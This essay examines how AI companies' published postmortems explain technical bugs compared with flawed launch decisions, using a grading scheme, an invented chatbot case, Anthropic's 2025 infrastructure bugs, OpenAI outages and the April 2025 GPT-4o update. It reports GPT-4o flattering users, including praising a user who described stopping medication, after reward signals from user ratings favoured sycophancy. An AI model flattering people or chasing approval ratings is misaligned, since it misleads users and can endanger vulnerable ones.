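# How AI company postmortems disclose flawed launch decisions compared with technical bugs

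## What a postmortem can admit and how to grade it

In the software industry, a postmortem is a written account of what went wrong, whom it affected, why it happened and what the company will do to prevent it from happening again. Companies that run large online services have long written postmortems for their own engineers, and they publish some of them when customers have noticed the problem. An AI company may also publish one after its chatbot starts flattering users or its model's answers get worse for a few weeks, and people outside the company often have little other information about what happened. From here on, "postmortem" means a published account written by the company responsible.

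A postmortem can describe the technical failure, such as a bug, a wrong setting, or a training run that had an unintended effect. It can also describe what people did, including which tests they ran, who decided to release the product, and what that person had heard beforehand. A company can explain the technical failure thoroughly and write almost nothing about what people did. Judging whether AI companies do this requires exact definitions and a way to measure disclosure.

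### Where the practice came from

Postmortems took their present form in site reliability engineering, Google's name for keeping large computer services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on the subject, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps people took to contain it, its root causes and the follow-up actions. Teams agree beforehand on what triggers one. Common triggers are downtime that users can see, any data loss, an engineer having to undo a release, a slow repair, or a monitoring system that missed the problem. Senior engineers then review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause analysis went deep enough.

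Google also wants its postmortems to be blameless. The writer looks for the causes of an incident without accusing any person or team, and assumes that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google traces the idea to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill people.

The case for it is practical. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, which first appeared on the engineering blog of the online marketplace Etsy, describes a vicious circle. A company punishes an engineer for a mistake, other engineers stop volunteering details, managers then know less about how the work really gets done, and the next mistake becomes more likely. So Etsy let engineers describe what they did, what they saw and what they had assumed, without fear of punishment. (A commenter on The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, who links to the Etsy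 post as their own, claims to have coined the term "blameless postmortem".)

A blameless postmortem can examine decisions. A second Google chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, imagines a meeting at which a vice president complains that someone must have known the plan was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened. An engineer instead asks whether there were warning signs and why the company might have dismissed them. An honest answer would explain the whole decision without naming anyone, though whether blamelessness makes published accounts less detailed in practice is a separate dispute.

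All this concerns documents that colleagues write for colleagues. Google recommends sharing them widely, perhaps even with customers, and regards an honest one as a way to restore trust. But a published account also has readers outside the company, and the company chooses what to leave out. Reports to regulators are not postmortems in the sense used here, because the public does not get them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, those reports go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities.

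### What happens before a release

Much of the conduct a company could admit to happened before the launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem about an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, describes how the company reviewed new models at the time. Other developers' reviews will differ in the details.

The first checks listed are automated evaluations. Engineers run the new model on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation, and use the scores to estimate how useful the model will be. Expert testers, employees who know how the company wants its models to behave, also spend a lot of time using the model. OpenAI informally calls these tests "vibe checks" and uses them to notice things that the automated tests and user trials might miss.

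Some safety evaluations are blocking, meaning that a failure stops the launch. At OpenAI, these dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company was also extending its tests for hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but it had used those more to track progress than to block launches. A company can therefore truthfully write in a postmortem that it tested for a problem, even if no result could have stopped the release. OpenAI also checks its most advanced models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and uses red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model.

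A model that gets this far goes to a small number of users in an A/B test. The company compares them with people who still have the old version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product.

Finally, someone decides whether to launch. A launch gate is any check that a model must pass before release, but people still have to weigh the results, particularly when they conflict. Under the 2025 safety rules in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviewed reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, judged the remaining risk, and advised the company's leadership, who decided whether the model was safe enough to deploy. A company that writes "we reviewed the model and chose to release it" has not disclosed whether its advisers and leadership agreed.

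These arrangements are changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was under revision after a model called Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber risk. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, which would add a check well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, so incidents can also inform these stages.

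### Technical causes and process causes

A technical cause is a fault in code, configuration, training or infrastructure that produced the failure. A process cause is a decision, rule, schedule or gap in responsibility that let the failure happen or continue. A company makes a process admission when it states a process cause of its own failure.

In an invented case, an online furniture shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. On March 3 it releases a new version of its support chatbot, and until March 11 the chatbot mistakenly tells about two thousand customers that they have 90 days.

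The chatbot looks up the policy in the shop's own documents before it answers, and it promised this because it found a withdrawn page from an old promotion. The new version came with a rebuilt search index, and the rebuild dropped the filter that had kept withdrawn pages out. That is the technical cause. An engineer could restore the filter, explain the fault in two clear paragraphs and stop there.

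It is still useful to ask why a chatbot without the filter could reach customers. The automated tests measured politeness, speed and whether the customer got an answer, but didn't compare the answers about refunds with the current policy. Two support agents who tried the new version reported that it seemed generous. The head of product had their report, and also an A/B test in which customers rated the new version well above the old one because it offered them money, and released it. The agents' report counted for little because the new chatbot was due by the start of the spring sale on March 5, and the finance team, which sets the refund policy, had no say in chatbot releases.

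Separately, the failure lasted eight days because complaints went to the billing department, which had no way to reach the people who ran the chatbot. The risk from the chatbot's refund promises had no owner, meaning that no person or team had both the duty and the authority to act on it.

This example is invented, so it proves little by itself. But we can generally expect both technical and process causes, because an AI product reaches users only if somebody releases it, so a harmful fault either got past a check or never faced one. The second definition could then be trivial, since the decision to release "let" every failure happen. A decision or rule therefore counts as a process cause only if an alternative available to the company at the time would have prevented or shortened the failure. Some failures will have no process cause under this condition. For example, a fault that sensible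 tests could not have found, and that the company fixed within the hour, may have only a technical cause.

Repeatedly asking why in this way is an old method from Toyota's factories, and it has known weaknesses. Two people who ask the same questions can arrive at different causes, and each question has several answers, but the questioner tends to follow only one. The chain of questions also has no natural end, so here it stops when the answer is something the company could not have decided differently.

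Accident investigators drew a similar distinction long ago. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board complained that many inquiries find the technical cause, connect it to a variant of "operator error" and stop there. For the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the board wrote a separate "organizational cause statement", which located causes in the history and culture of the shuttle program. In medicine, *It is time to talk about people* applies a distinction by James Reason, who studied human error, between active failures and latent errors. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, while latent errors are weaknesses that remain in the system until something triggers them. Process causes overlap heavily with latent errors, but they also include the launch decision itself, which is not latent.

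Some events have both a technical side and a process side. Suppose the shop had trained its chatbot to earn high ratings from customers, and the chatbot learned that generous promises earn them. How that training shaped the answers is a technical matter, but the decision to target ratings, perhaps after a colleague had objected, is a matter of process. The same applies to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's message. The effect of its wording is technical, while its approval is part of the process. A postmortem can explain the technical effect very well and still omit the decision behind it.

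### Two grades for disclosure

There is no common standard for how much of this a company should disclose, as Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, when the company announced its own voluntary scheme. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. Fried and Sabin report that cases ready for disclosure are published within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, with a slower track for complex cases. These deadlines help, but a company can meet them with a shallow account.

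The grades below were therefore created for this reference, and no company or regulator uses them. Each postmortem gets two scores from 0 to 4, one for technical detail and one for process detail.

| Grade | Technical detail | Process detail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Names the component that failed | Names a check that was missing |
| 2 | Explains the mechanism | Calls a decision a mistake |
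| 3 | Adds dates and the share of users affected | Tells what the deciders knew and why they chose as they did |
| 4 | Gives enough for an outside engineer to check | Tells who had the authority and what pressures they faced |

The furniture shop's postmortem would get a technical score of 1 if the shop reported only "a problem with our search index". Describing the dropped filter and the old promotion page would raise the score to 2. Adding the dates and the share of refund conversations that went wrong (say, 4%) would raise it to 3. A 4 would require enough detail for an engineer elsewhere to reproduce the fault, such as the configuration change and a few sample queries.

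The process side of the same postmortem might read as follows.

- Grade 0: "Some customers received incorrect information about refunds. We have corrected the problem and apologize."
- Grade 1: "Before release, we had no test that compared the assistant's answers about refunds with our current policy."
- Grade 2: "We should not have released this version on March 3. That was a mistake."
- Grade 3: "Two support agents had told us that the refund answers seemed generous. We also had a trial in which customers clearly preferred the new version. We trusted the trial, because we took the agents' remark to be about tone."
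- Grade 4: "Our head of product had sole authority over the release. The finance team, which sets refund policy, had no power to stop it. The spring sale was two days away and we had committed to having the assistant ready."

Even the last of these is blameless in Google's sense. It identifies a role, because authority belongs to roles, but it accuses no one, and a reader could easily conclude that most people in that role would have done the same.

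An account gets the highest grade whose required content it includes, even if it lacks the content for a lower grade. A company might fully explain its reasoning and still maintain that the decision was right, which tells the public more than a bare apology does. The grades measure what a company states, not how bad the failure was. A 0 for process doesn't prove concealment, because sometimes there is nothing to admit.

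The two scales are also not quite comparable, because an outside engineer can check a technical 4, at least in principle, while almost nobody outside the company can check a process 4. Readers have to take the company's word for who knew what. A one-grade difference between the two columns therefore means little, but a 4 beside a 0 is hard to explain by where each scale draws the lines between grades.

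The grader can be biased too. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions in an investigator's model of accidents shape the analysis and therefore its results. Someone who looks for organizational causes will usually find some. Grading only what the company wrote, and not what the grader suspects, limits this bias.

### Hard wordings

Four stock phrases fall near the border. Apart from one sentence of OpenAI's, the wordings here are invented.

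"Our tests did not catch it" may mean that a relevant test gave the wrong answer or that no such test existed. It becomes a process admission, at grade 1, once the company specifies the check it lacked. OpenAI's "We didn't catch this before launch", from its 2025 sycophancy postmortem, would score 0 alone, but the company went on to name the missing evaluation and much else. The phrase can also leave out that people noticed the problem. The furniture shop could accurately write that its tests did not catch the refund problem, even though two of its employees did.

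A company that blames "human error" tells the public only that a person was involved, which was never in doubt. Kitchen Soap borrows a distinction between first and second stories from the safety literature. In a first story, human error is the cause of the failure, while in a second story it is the effect of deeper weaknesses in the organization, and the interesting question is why the action made sense to the person at the time. "An engineer deleted the filter by mistake" is a first story and gets a 0 for process. "An engineer could delete the filter without a second person looking at the change" gets a 1. A postmortem that gets the diagnosis wrong tends to get the remedy wrong too. Google prints a deliberately bad postmortem whose only preventive measure is to "make humans less error-prone", and comments that changing systems and processes works more reliably than trying to change people.

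"Misconfiguration" scores a 1 on the technical scale if the company specifies which setting was wrong and a 2 if it explains what the setting did. It scores nothing for process because it leaves out that somebody chose the value and that some rule, or the lack of one, let the value go live unexamined.

The hardest explanation to grade is "an employee acted without authorization", because it mentions authority and so seems to belong near the top of the process scale. But Grade 4 requires saying who had the authority, and this explanation identifies only who lacked it. It also places the cause outside the company's own decisions by implying that the company had a rule and somebody broke it. If one person could change a product for every user against the rules, nothing enforced the rule, and that is the process cause. A company admits this cause when it writes "our review step did not apply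 to changes of this kind", but not when it writes only about the employee.

A decision can count as a process cause, but blaming the person who made it is not enough if an equally skilled replacement could fail the same way under the same conditions. In that case, the company has yet to name the cause that matters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put "the manager who made the wrong decision" on the same list as the worker who forgot a bolt. It warned that inquiries that end with such a person lead to a repair and a dismissal or some retraining, and then to the mistaken belief that the problem is solved. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, which also draws on Reason, observes that blaming individuals is easier and arguably more satisfying than blaming institutions, but makes recurring traps very hard to find.

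This counts somewhat against grade 2. "We made the wrong decision" is better than "a manager made the wrong decision" because the company accepts the decision as its own, but neither explains how a sensible group of people came to make it, so the scale has two more steps. None of this excuses individuals. Spaceflight Now quotes the board as saying that people "always must assume responsibility for their actions", and that NASA could not solve its problems simply through retirements, resignations or transfers.

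### The remedy test

Companies often promise to fix process problems that they haven't admitted. The furniture shop might never mention the finance team in its explanation, then announce under "next steps" that finance will sign off on every future release of the chatbot. If the sign-off is new, a reader can infer that it was missing on March 3. The remedy test is to infer an unstated process cause from a promised process change.

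OpenAI's sycophancy postmortem contains enough detail to test whether past flaws can be inferred from promised fixes. OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behavior for each launch, which suggests that such approval had been weak or absent. It also wrote there that its review of general behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked safety risks. The inference holds in this case, but this is only one postmortem, and it is unusually open.

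A company may add a check that would not have prevented the failure. If the shop responds to its refund problem by having a second person approve all changes to the system prompt, that could be a good idea, but the fault was in the search index, so the new rule doesn't help explain how the false refunds got through. Someone may have wanted the rule long before the failure. OpenAI's list also has a doubtful item, an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. Users in its A/B test had liked the flattering model, and it isn't obvious that volunteers would have liked it less.

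So we can reasonably infer from a new rule that one was missing only if the rule would have prevented or shortened the failure had it been in force on launch day, and only if it is really new and not an old rule restated more firmly. Vague promises fail this test because nobody can tell what they would have changed. Google objects to action items that begin with "Improve" or "Make better" for much the same reason, that nobody can tell when they are done.

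The test also doesn't work in reverse, because a list of purely technical fixes does not show that the causes were purely technical. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that a narrow diagnosis produces narrow corrections. A company that never examined its launch decision will therefore have no fixes to promise for it. A cause that the reader infers does not change the process grade, because the company did not admit it.

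## How fully code and infrastructure faults are described

In August 2025, many users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic explained why on September 17 in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a long post on its engineering site. The company wrote that it doesn't usually share so much detail about its infrastructure, and parts of the post are technical enough to serve as a benchmark for other postmortems.

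The three bugs were in the software that runs the models, not in the models themselves. Training sets a model's internal numbers, but the same model can give worse answers if the software running it across many computers goes wrong. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access through its own API (the interface that lets other programs use the model) and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Customers are supposed to get the same quality whichever chip or service they use.

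### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In August Anthropic was preparing servers that would give one model, Sonnet 4, a context window of a million tokens, meaning it could consider that many words or pieces of words at once. On August 5, some short requests began going to those servers by mistake. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

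The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Many people therefore had a normal session while some had a bad one throughout, which helps explain why users disagreed about whether anything was wrong. If the 16% had been spread randomly across messages, someone who sent ten messages in that hour would have had about an 83% chance of at least one being misrouted, and almost nobody would have had all ten misrouted.

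About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and says the fix had reached every platform by September 18.

These figures earn a 3 on the technical scale. A 4 would require an explanation of why servers for very long texts gave worse answers to short ones, and Anthropic doesn't offer one. Outsiders guessed at the cause. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, supposed that these servers ran a differently trained version of the model, while a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) suspected some form of memory compression.

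### Corrupted output

On August 25, Anthropic made an error when it changed the configuration of the TPU servers behind its own API. A feature meant only to make the servers faster sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the response. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic undid the change. It then added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

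Anthropic explains this fault much less fully, so the explanation scores a 1. It gives dates and symptoms, but not which setting was wrong, how the setting distorted the probabilities, or what share of responses it spoiled.

In *30th August 2025*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an earlier notice in which Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, from August 25 to 28. The company blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs a finished model, and had reversed it for Opus 4.1. Since the dates match, this was probably the same change that the postmortem describes. If so, Anthropic withdrew it from Opus 4.1 but left it on Sonnet 4 for another five days, and the postmortem does not explain the delay.

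### A compiler fault in choosing the next word

To write a response, Claude calculates a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one of those tokens at random according to the probabilities. Picking from every possible token would occasionally produce nonsense, so Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely token downward until they reach a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the remaining tokens. For example, if the candidates after "The cat sat on the" are "mat" at 0.90, "floor" at 0.08 and "sofa" at 0.015, with thousands of others sharing the remaining 0.005, then at a threshold of 0.99 only those three can be picked.

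The software has to sort the candidates to do this, which is difficult because Anthropic's models are too large for one chip and the calculation runs across dozens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on TPUs the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always take the top candidate. In the example, "mat" would disappear and Claude would write "floor" instead. The engineers added a workaround.

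The cause was a mismatch in rounding. Anthropic's models calculate these probabilities in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor is better suited to 32 bits, so XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. A setting called xla_allow_excess_precision enables this by default. The numbers 0.4512 and 0.4518, for instance, are identical in the 16-bit format but different in the 32-bit one. Two steps that should have identified the same top candidate could therefore produce different results, and the candidate was dropped.

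In August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code to fix the rounding problem and removed the December workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in "approximate top-k", a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut is supposed to make errors only among very unlikely tokens, where they hardly matter, but it returned completely wrong results for some model configurations and batch sizes. The bug came and went depending on what ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

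Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, its small model, and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change in Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that users' complaints fitted the bug. It also did so in Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there, and it replaced the shortcut with an exact method. The post includes the December patch and short programs that reproduce the rounding problem and the faulty shortcut, so an engineer with access to TPUs could test much of the explanation. The post is a clear 4, despite a minor inconsistency in the release date, which is given as August 25 in one place and August 26 in another.

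| Fault | Dates | Models | Share affected | Technical grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 to September 18, first fix September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 3 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 1 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 4 |

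Because of the compiler fault, the post as a whole scores a 4. Engineers mostly admired the post. Willison (2025), in *17th September 2025*, was "really glad" to see so much detail, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Clive Chan of OpenAI, a direct competitor, congratulating the people who did the debugging and the writing. Kellogg also appreciated the details, but called them "the minimum level of transparency" and thought customers deserved more. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter called it sneaky to omit how many requests the compiler fault had affected.

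### What Anthropic wrote about its own process

Anthropic was also fairly open about why it took so long to find the bugs. Before a release, it normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers made spot checks. A change went first to a small "canary" group so that faults would show up before it reached everyone. The bugs got past all of these checks. The evaluations missed the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, so its final answer may still be right.

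Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not investigate until late in the month. Even then, it had no good way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately suspected that day's load balancing change, which looked routine. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations where the bugs appeared. These rules count as a process cause because they prolonged the failure, but they are easy to admit because most customers would want to keep them.

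Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a real decline is hard to see. Because Anthropic accepts this as its own mistake, its post gets a 2 for process.

A score of 3 could be justified. Anthropic explains that its engineers removed the December workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem, which was a sensible reason. However, it doesn't describe what tests they ran on the new code before releasing it, or say whether anyone asked what else the workaround might be doing.

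Anthropic discloses the facts behind another process cause but leaves readers to connect them. It had chosen the approximate shortcut because it was much faster than the exact method. During the investigation, its engineers found that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow, and they switched to it with a minor loss of efficiency. So for some unknown period, Anthropic had run a riskier method for a speed advantage that had largely disappeared. If it had measured that advantage again before August, it could have avoided the compiler fault. Anthropic presents the discovery as part of the fix, not as something it had overlooked.

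The post contains almost nothing about the decisions around the releases. It doesn't identify who approves infrastructure changes, explain why two risky ones went out within about a day of each other, or mention staffing. InfoQ quotes a LinkedIn apology from Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, who mentioned capacity and reliability problems "throughout much of July and August". A process 4 would cover whether those problems overstretched the engineers or rushed the releases. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether running on three hardware platforms was worth the slower development and worse customer experience. Anthropic says it uses them to get enough capacity and geographic reach, but it doesn't discuss whether the arrangement had made this kind of failure more likely.

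The remedy test adds little to what Anthropic admitted. Anthropic's new check for unexpected characters easily passes the test, because a program can spot Thai script in an English answer. The check would probably have caught the corrupted output on August 25, and its later addition implies that it was missing then. Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. The routing error existed only there, so we can infer that the earlier evaluations had not covered the live system well enough. More sensitive evaluations would also have helped, but Anthropic had already conceded that the old ones were weak. Its promise of better debugging tools is too vague to support any inference. None of these changes concerns who may approve a release or how fast Anthropic may roll it out.

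Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ also quotes, found another gap by reading the published code. The program for the compiler bug only prints its results, whereas a proper automated test would check them and fail if they were wrong. He took this as a sign that Anthropic had no unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) in this area, and objected that the company's remedy was just more evaluations. He may be mistaken, since he was extrapolating from one snippet. But he could raise the point only because Anthropic had published the code, so a very full technical account can expose process causes that the company never mentions.

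### The denial of deliberate degradation

Near the top of the post, Anthropic denies what many of its customers suspected: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It attributes the problems users had reported to "infrastructure bugs alone".

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes speculation among developers in late August that Anthropic had secretly lowered quality to save computing capacity. The timing added to the suspicion. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), by a customer who had read the company's first short admissions, pointed out that the trouble overlapped with new usage limits on Claude Code, dated August 28.

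One Hacker News commenter thought the post was so detailed because Anthropic knew nobody would believe it had not been cutting costs unless it could show what had really happened. The technical account answers that suspicion quite well. It gives specific causes and dates, and part of it can be tested. The symptoms also don't look like cost-cutting, since inserting Thai greetings or sending short requests to servers meant for very long ones would be an unlikely way to save computing power.

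Anthropic showed that three bugs existed, but that doesn't establish everything in its denial, because showing that nothing else went wrong is harder. In the same post, it admitted that its evaluations had missed the decline and that its engineers could not read many of the affected conversations. It is hard to see how the company could then know that the bugs alone explained what users had reported, though they probably explained most of it.

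The wording also changed slightly. On September 9, Anthropic wrote on its status page *Model output quality* (2025) that it never "intentionally" degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Its statement eight days later omitted both "intentionally" and "other factors". Taken literally, the later sentence rules out three reasons for lowering quality and leaves others open, such as cost. I don't think this matters much, because the two statements together cover any deliberate reduction.

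A more serious limit is that the denial covers only deliberate reductions in quality. Companies also make changes that they expect to be harmless but that carry some risk to quality. Two of the three bugs came from work on speed. The corrupted output began with a performance optimization, and the compiler fault lay in a shortcut that Anthropic used because it was fast. Anthropic acknowledged in a late-August notice that it often made changes to improve efficiency, according to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). Someone at Anthropic decided how much testing such changes needed, and that decision could have been poor even if the denial is entirely true. The customer with the blog made a similar point more bluntly: "Users don't experience intent; we experience results."

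When people complained about Claude Code again in the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a similar explanation, saying the issues had "specific technical causes" (Fortune, 2026).

### OpenAI's outage reports

OpenAI's accounts of its outages are similarly thorough about the technology. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains why all of the company's services failed or slowed down badly for more than four hours on December 11, 2024.

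OpenAI manages its servers in large groups, or clusters, with a program called Kubernetes. That afternoon it installed a new monitoring service meant to make the system more reliable. The service caused every server in a cluster to send resource-intensive requests to the cluster's control plane, the part that administers the rest. In the largest clusters, thousands of servers did this at once and the control plane collapsed. OpenAI's programs depended on it to look up each other's addresses. The programs had stored copies of the addresses, so they seemed to work normally at first, but the copies expired over the next 20 minutes and the programs lost contact with each other. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the monitoring service, and it was too overloaded to respond.

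OpenAI's postmortem gets a technical score of 3 because it includes a timeline to the minute, but not a 4 because it includes no configuration or code. Like Anthropic, OpenAI used its explanation to dismiss other suspected causes, saying that neither a security incident nor a recent launch had caused the outage.

The process side also gets a 3. OpenAI says its engineers had worried beforehand about how much processing power and memory the new service would use. They measured both in every cluster and tried the service in a test cluster, where it worked, but "no precautions were taken" to measure the load on the control plane. OpenAI's account shows what the engineers knew and why they went ahead, so the imbalance between technical and process detail doesn't appear in this case. However, these were engineering decisions, and OpenAI doesn't mention who approved the rollout or why it went so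 fast, reaching all clusters in 29 minutes according to the timeline.

*Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a commentary on a blog about system failures, praises the "good details" and partly defends the engineers, since software can pass every test and still fail under full load, and even a small trial on live traffic may not reveal the problem. That defense is fair, but a slower rollout would probably have helped here. If OpenAI had waited half an hour after changing its first large cluster, the stored addresses there would have expired and the failure would have appeared before it spread.

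OpenAI reached much the same conclusion and promised to release all infrastructure configuration changes in monitored phases, which suggests that some had not been released that way before. An overload had locked engineers out, so OpenAI also promised them emergency access.

OpenAI made similar promises after later failures. In June 2025, an automatic update cut many servers off from the network, and at the peak about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI reported that recovery took longer because it had no emergency tool for restoring connections. Two weeks later, a faulty routing rule made most requests to one of its main interfaces fail for 13 minutes, and OpenAI promised "stricter reviews and staged roll-outs" for network configuration changes (*Increased errors in the API*, 2025). After a configuration change disrupted several products in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised stronger validation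 and rollout controls for infrastructure configuration changes.

By June 2026, OpenAI had already promised careful rollouts for configuration changes, so the remedy test can't show what had been missing. The 2024 rule may have had exceptions, engineers may not have followed it, or it may not have been enough even when they did. Each problem would need a different remedy. OpenAI's later reports explain the new faults without mentioning the earlier promise, so customers can't tell which problem occurred.

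## Reviewers who were overruled

An overruled reviewer is someone whose job is to judge a release and who raises a concern that the company leaves unresolved when it launches. The ChatGPT outage of December 2024 was different. The engineers whose monitoring service caused it had worried about the wrong thing beforehand, but nobody had ignored them.

A company overrules its reviewers when it launches despite a concern they raised, without reasonably weighing it. Concerns that employees kept to themselves don't count, and neither do concerns that the company considered and reasonably rejected. When the furniture shop's two support agents reported that the new chatbot seemed generous, the head of product could have compared fifty of its refund answers with the shop's policy. If all fifty had been right, releasing the chatbot would have been reasonable, even if the fifty-first had been wrong.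 Instead, the head of product overruled the agents by assuming they meant the chatbot's tone and releasing it. A launch can go well by luck after a company overrules its reviewers, so the outcome doesn't show whether it did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. Users noticed almost immediately that ChatGPT had started to flatter them. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported for The New York Times that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT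 congratulated the user on speaking the truth so clearly.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. On Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Fortune.

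OpenAI traced the flattery to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the chatbot's memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

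An invented example shows how the thumbs signal can outweigh the primary signal. Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If it has two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64.

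The same arithmetic shows why testing each change separately may not help. If two changes each move a fifth of the weight toward whatever users like, engineers who test them one at a time will see candid answers both times, and flattery will appear only when they combine the two. OpenAI's changes had also looked beneficial individually.

Users may be especially poor judges of flattery aimed at themselves. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT users who click the thumbs-up button do both.

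Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers had indicated that the model "felt" slightly off, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' concerns alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and a week later it wrote that "this was the wrong call".

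### Two posts in one week

That admission was missing from OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29. The longer postmortem followed on May 2.

| | April 29 | May 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Too much focus on short-term feedback | A new thumbs signal and other changes weakened the primary signal |
| Tests before launch | Not mentioned | Results looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
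| Expert testers | Not mentioned | Some felt the behavior was slightly off |
| Launch decision | Not mentioned | A mistake, with the reason for it |
| Technical grade | 1 | 2 |
| Process grade | 2 | 3 |

The process grade for the first post is a little generous. OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and Anthropic got a 2 for a similar concession about noisy evaluations. But OpenAI's concession was about how to train the model. The company did not disclose in that post that anyone had tried the update beforehand and disliked it, or even that it had made a separate decision to release the update. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the first post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good outage postmortem, and thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the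 testers.

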